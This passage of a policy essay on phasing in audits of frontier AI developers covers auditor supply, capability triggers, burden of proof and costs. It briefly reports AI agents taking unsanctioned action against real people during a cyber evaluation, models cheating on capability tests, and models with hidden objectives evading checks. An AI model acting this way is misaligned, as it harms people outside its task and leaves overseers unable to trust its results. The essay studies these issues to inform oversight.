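With a fixed date, five developers could have full teams of twelve people and the other three almost nobody, or all eight could have teams of seven or eight. With a trigger alone, developers would have two audits a year until mid-2032, more than two years longer than planned. The backstop limits the delay to nine months and leaves teams of nine or ten, which seems the least bad result.

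The table makes the trigger look better than it is, though, because it assumes that supply grows at the same rate under every design. Until continuous oversight starts, the law creates only 384 person-months of paid work a year, enough for about 61 auditors, but the readiness test requires 183. Someone would have to spend about $61 million a year employing the other 122 before any developer had to hire them, and few investors would do that for a duty with no definite start date. The backstop only partly solves this problem, because the firms would still have to hire well before they earned any income from the new staff.

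Building up the resident teams gradually would be better. A team of four at each developer takes 4 × 12 × 8 = 384 person-months a year, the same as auditing each developer twice a year. The law could replace the twice-yearly audits with teams of four, then require teams of eight and finally twelve. Teams of eight take 768 person-months a year, which auditors could supply by October 2028 at 50 percent annual growth and by March 2030 at 25 percent. Each increase would give paid experience to people needed for the next one.

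Growth of 50 percent a year is plausible, since the number of Pentagon assessors grew faster than that before their deadline. However, those assessors only had to learn a fixed list of requirements.

### The danger grows while auditors train

AI models become more capable while a state waits for auditors, whereas plastic bottles did not become more dangerous while California waited for recyclers to build plants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how quickly models are getting better at cyberattacks.

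In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

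AISI then built tougher networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that preparing Zero Energy took five months. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts succeeded, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

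These results overstate what an ordinary user could do to a real company, mainly because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). However, AISI thought larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

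Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large jump in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays skeptics' reasonable point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. So the tests are better evidence of how fast the ability to cause harm is growing than of how much harm will follow.

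Illinois signed its audit law on 6 July 2026, and the first audits are due from 1 January 2028, almost 18 months later. Levi and colleagues explain that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Only about a quarter of that delay had passed when AISI announced the Zero Energy result.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long human experts need for them. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over 18 months, the two rates give:

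2^(18/8) ≈ 5 times as long

2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14 times as long

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this may have been a one-time jump. Auditing capacity that grows by 50 percent a year would increase only 1.8-fold over the same 18 months. Task length and auditors' working time are different quantities, so the ratio doesn't measure risk. But auditors probably couldn't keep up by hiring alone.

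More capable models are also harder to audit. Zero Energy could show that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but not where GPT-6.2 Astra's ability ends, and a harder network would take more months to build. Testing can itself be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, and it has since changed its security arrangements.

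Suppose that for such reasons the work in each audit grows by 20 percent a year. If supply grows by 50 percent a year, it then grows only 25 percent a year relative to need (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25), so continuous oversight becomes possible after five years instead of less than three. If supply grows by 25 percent a year, it gains only about 4 percent a year relative to need, and continuous oversight takes 27 years. A small error in estimating the difficulty of audits can therefore matter more than whether hiring is fast or slow.

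A schedule tied only to capacity can leave the most dangerous models least checked. Auditors find the most capable models hardest to test, so they pass the readiness test for those models last, and the lenient rule applies until they do. Meanwhile, a weaker model that auditors understand well would face the full requirement. Developers sometimes allow testing without a legal duty, as OpenAI did when it let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but they remain free to refuse the next test.

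### Linking the steps to capability

One remedy is to let a dangerous capability bring the next step forward for the developer concerned:

Start date = the earliest of the latest start date, readiness + 6 months, and a capability finding + 90 days

If the law had been in force and had counted an unaided break-in to a hardened network as a capability finding, AISI's announcement on 1 December 2026 would have put OpenAI under stricter oversight from 1 March 2027, ten months before the first Illinois audits.

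Today's workforce could continuously oversee two developers. Continuous oversight takes 144 person-months a year per developer, and a limited audit takes 12. Overseeing two developers continuously and giving the other six limited audits would take 288 + 72 = 360 person-months, just within the supply of 378. Moving a third developer to continuous oversight would raise the total to 492. Auditors could therefore concentrate on the greatest hazards now, but only while no more than two developers reach the threshold.

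The threshold is hard to write. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) suggests four risk levels, each defined by examples of what a model can do, with actions fixed in advance. At the third level, a developer without adequate safeguards could not deploy the model, and at the fourth it could not develop the model further. The examples are more precise than terms some developers use, such as "significant uplift", but people would still dispute whether an unlisted task was as dangerous as the listed ones.

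Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may quickly go out of date and be hard to revise. It proposes regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models instead. An audit schedule could combine the two approaches, using company size to decide who must have audits and model capability to decide how deep those audits go.

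A developer also has reason not to discover a capability that would bring stricter oversight, much as a Soviet factory manager had reason not to beat the plan. Government evaluators or independent auditors should therefore run the test. They would need to read the test records as well as the scores, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Restricting what nobody can verify

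If all eight developers crossed the threshold together, the law would again require 1,152 person-months of audit work, more than auditors could supply. It could then restrict how developers use the models. A company unable to show that a model has no hidden objective might have to keep it away from its training code and monitoring systems unless a person approves each change. Auditors can't yet reliably check a model for hidden objectives, but they can probably verify that a company follows this restriction by checking access logs and approvals.

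For public release, a developer might offer the model only to vetted customers until the missing check is complete. Developers already vary access by risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a stricter refusal policy and wider monitoring for accounts the company considers higher risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

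That is a large improvement, but refusals alone may not stop somebody who keeps trying. If attempts succeeded independently, ten would have a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting at least one answer. Closing the account after the second or third suspicious request would help more than a small rise in the refusal rate, unless the attacker can easily open another account.

When the model is sound, restrictions slow research and keep useful tools from customers, and they may last a long time if the verification problem proves hard. They also give little protection if someone steals the model or it causes harm during testing. A fair rule would state what evidence ends each restriction and make the panel review that restriction every six months.

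### Making the developer prove its claims

Under most current rules, a developer may use a model unless someone shows that the developer has broken a duty. For a few severe risks, a law could instead require the developer to show that the risk is low. Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited version of this, in which auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A developer that withheld its training logs without good reason could not then benefit from the missing evidence.

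The effect on incentives could be considerable. Suppose 5 percent of models have a serious hidden objective, and a test catches a share d of these without flagging any sound models. For a model that passes:

Remaining risk = 0.05 × (1 − d) / (0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95)

If d is 30 percent, the remaining risk is about 3.6 percent. If the law allows a model to operate without restrictions only when the risk is below 1 percent, d must be at least 81 percent. A developer that profits from a weak test under the ordinary rule would then have to improve the test. This is also why the illustrative schedule requires auditors to find 80 percent of planted defects before continuous oversight begins, although hidden objectives that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones.

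The weak point is the assumed starting risk of 5 percent, because nobody knows the true figure. At 1 percent, the developer would need no test at all, and at 20 percent it would need one that catches about 96 percent. An expert panel would have to choose the figure, and developers would press for a low one. Moving the burden of proof also doesn't create a test where none exists. If no test can meet the standard, the rule amounts to an indefinite restriction, and the legislature should say so when it votes.

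### Using AI to audit AI

AI could make up for the whole shortfall in hiring if it automated enough of the testing. Suppose testing makes up half of an audit and AI does four-fifths of it. An audit of 24 person-months would then take 14.4, and continuous oversight of all eight developers would take 691 person-months instead of 1,152. With 25 percent growth, auditors could supply 691 person-months by September 2029, about when the original plan, with 50 percent growth, reached 1,152.

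Some of the tools exist. AISI has released one that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did and another that stops a test once the result is precise enough. But running tests may already take fewer resources than preparing them. The 12 successful runs on Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000 at the median price, while the network took five months to prepare. Automation will therefore save much less than the example suggests unless AI can also design good tests.

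Brundage and colleagues expect that automation could lower the cost of audits, but also that higher stakes may justify spending the savings on more computing. Auditors would also have to test the AI tools on planted defects. Given how quickly models are improving, automation is probably the only remedy here that could keep pace with them for long, though it also depends the most on trusting AI.

### The case against the schedule

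Cost is a fairly weak objection, at least for the largest companies. At $500,000 per auditor, one audit a year would cost the eight developers about $15.5 million in total, and two would cost $30.5 million. Continuous oversight would cost $91.5 million, or $11.4 million per developer, somewhat above the several million dollars that Brundage and colleagues expect for their higher assurance levels. These figures exclude computing and the developers' own staff time.

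However, the cost falls unevenly. Continuous oversight would cost a company with annual revenue of $500 million 2.3 percent of that revenue, compared with about 0.06 percent for a company with $20 billion. Large companies might welcome a requirement that burdens their smaller competitors more. The Illinois revenue threshold protects small companies, but it would also exempt one with a dangerous model. It would be better to fund audits through a levy proportional to revenue and to require deeper audits based on model capability.

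A stronger objection is that the law could entrench weak methods. If a legislature had written The Last Ones into a statute as the official cyber test in April 2026, the test would have been out of date within months. AISI warned that April that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Planted defects could also become less useful as a test once developers learn what auditors usually plant. The statute should specify the detection rate and leave the choice of tests to the technical panel, with each approved test expiring after perhaps a year. Even then, a certificate may make a company appear safer than it is, and some critics would reasonably prefer no certificate to a misleading one.

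Developers outside the jurisdiction are the hardest problem. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities. If they do, a six-month limit on a domestic model may end just as an unaudited foreign model makes similar abilities available to everyone.

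This is a reason not to restrict public release for long over cyber risk alone, although even a few months would give defenders time to fix weaknesses. It is a weaker reason to oppose audits, which need not delay a release, and almost no reason to oppose limits on internal use, which address what a company's own model might do inside that company. A state can also require audits of foreign companies that sell to its residents, but it cannot stop people from downloading a model file.

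### A checklist for any proposed schedule

A legislator or critic can put these questions to any proposal, including the illustration above.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How does the law measure readiness? | It uses a word such as "adequate" without numbers |
| Does the count cover reliability as well as staff? | Nobody has tested the auditors with planted defects |
| What happens if supply grows half as fast as planned? | The duty has no latest start date, or no plan for a shortage |
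| Does each step pay for the people the next one needs? | Demand for auditors triples on a single day |
| Does the plan allow for audits becoming harder? | It assumes the same hours per audit every year |
| Can a dangerous capability bring a step forward? | All developers move on the same date, whatever their models can do |
| What may a developer do while a claim remains unverified? | It may use the model without limits |
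| Who runs the capability tests and chooses the auditors? | The developer does both |
| When do the approved tests expire? | The statute names a particular test |
| What does a violation cost? | The fine is less than the company saves, after allowing for the chance of detection |
| Which risks remain from developers the law cannot reach? | The proposal treats domestic compliance as safety |
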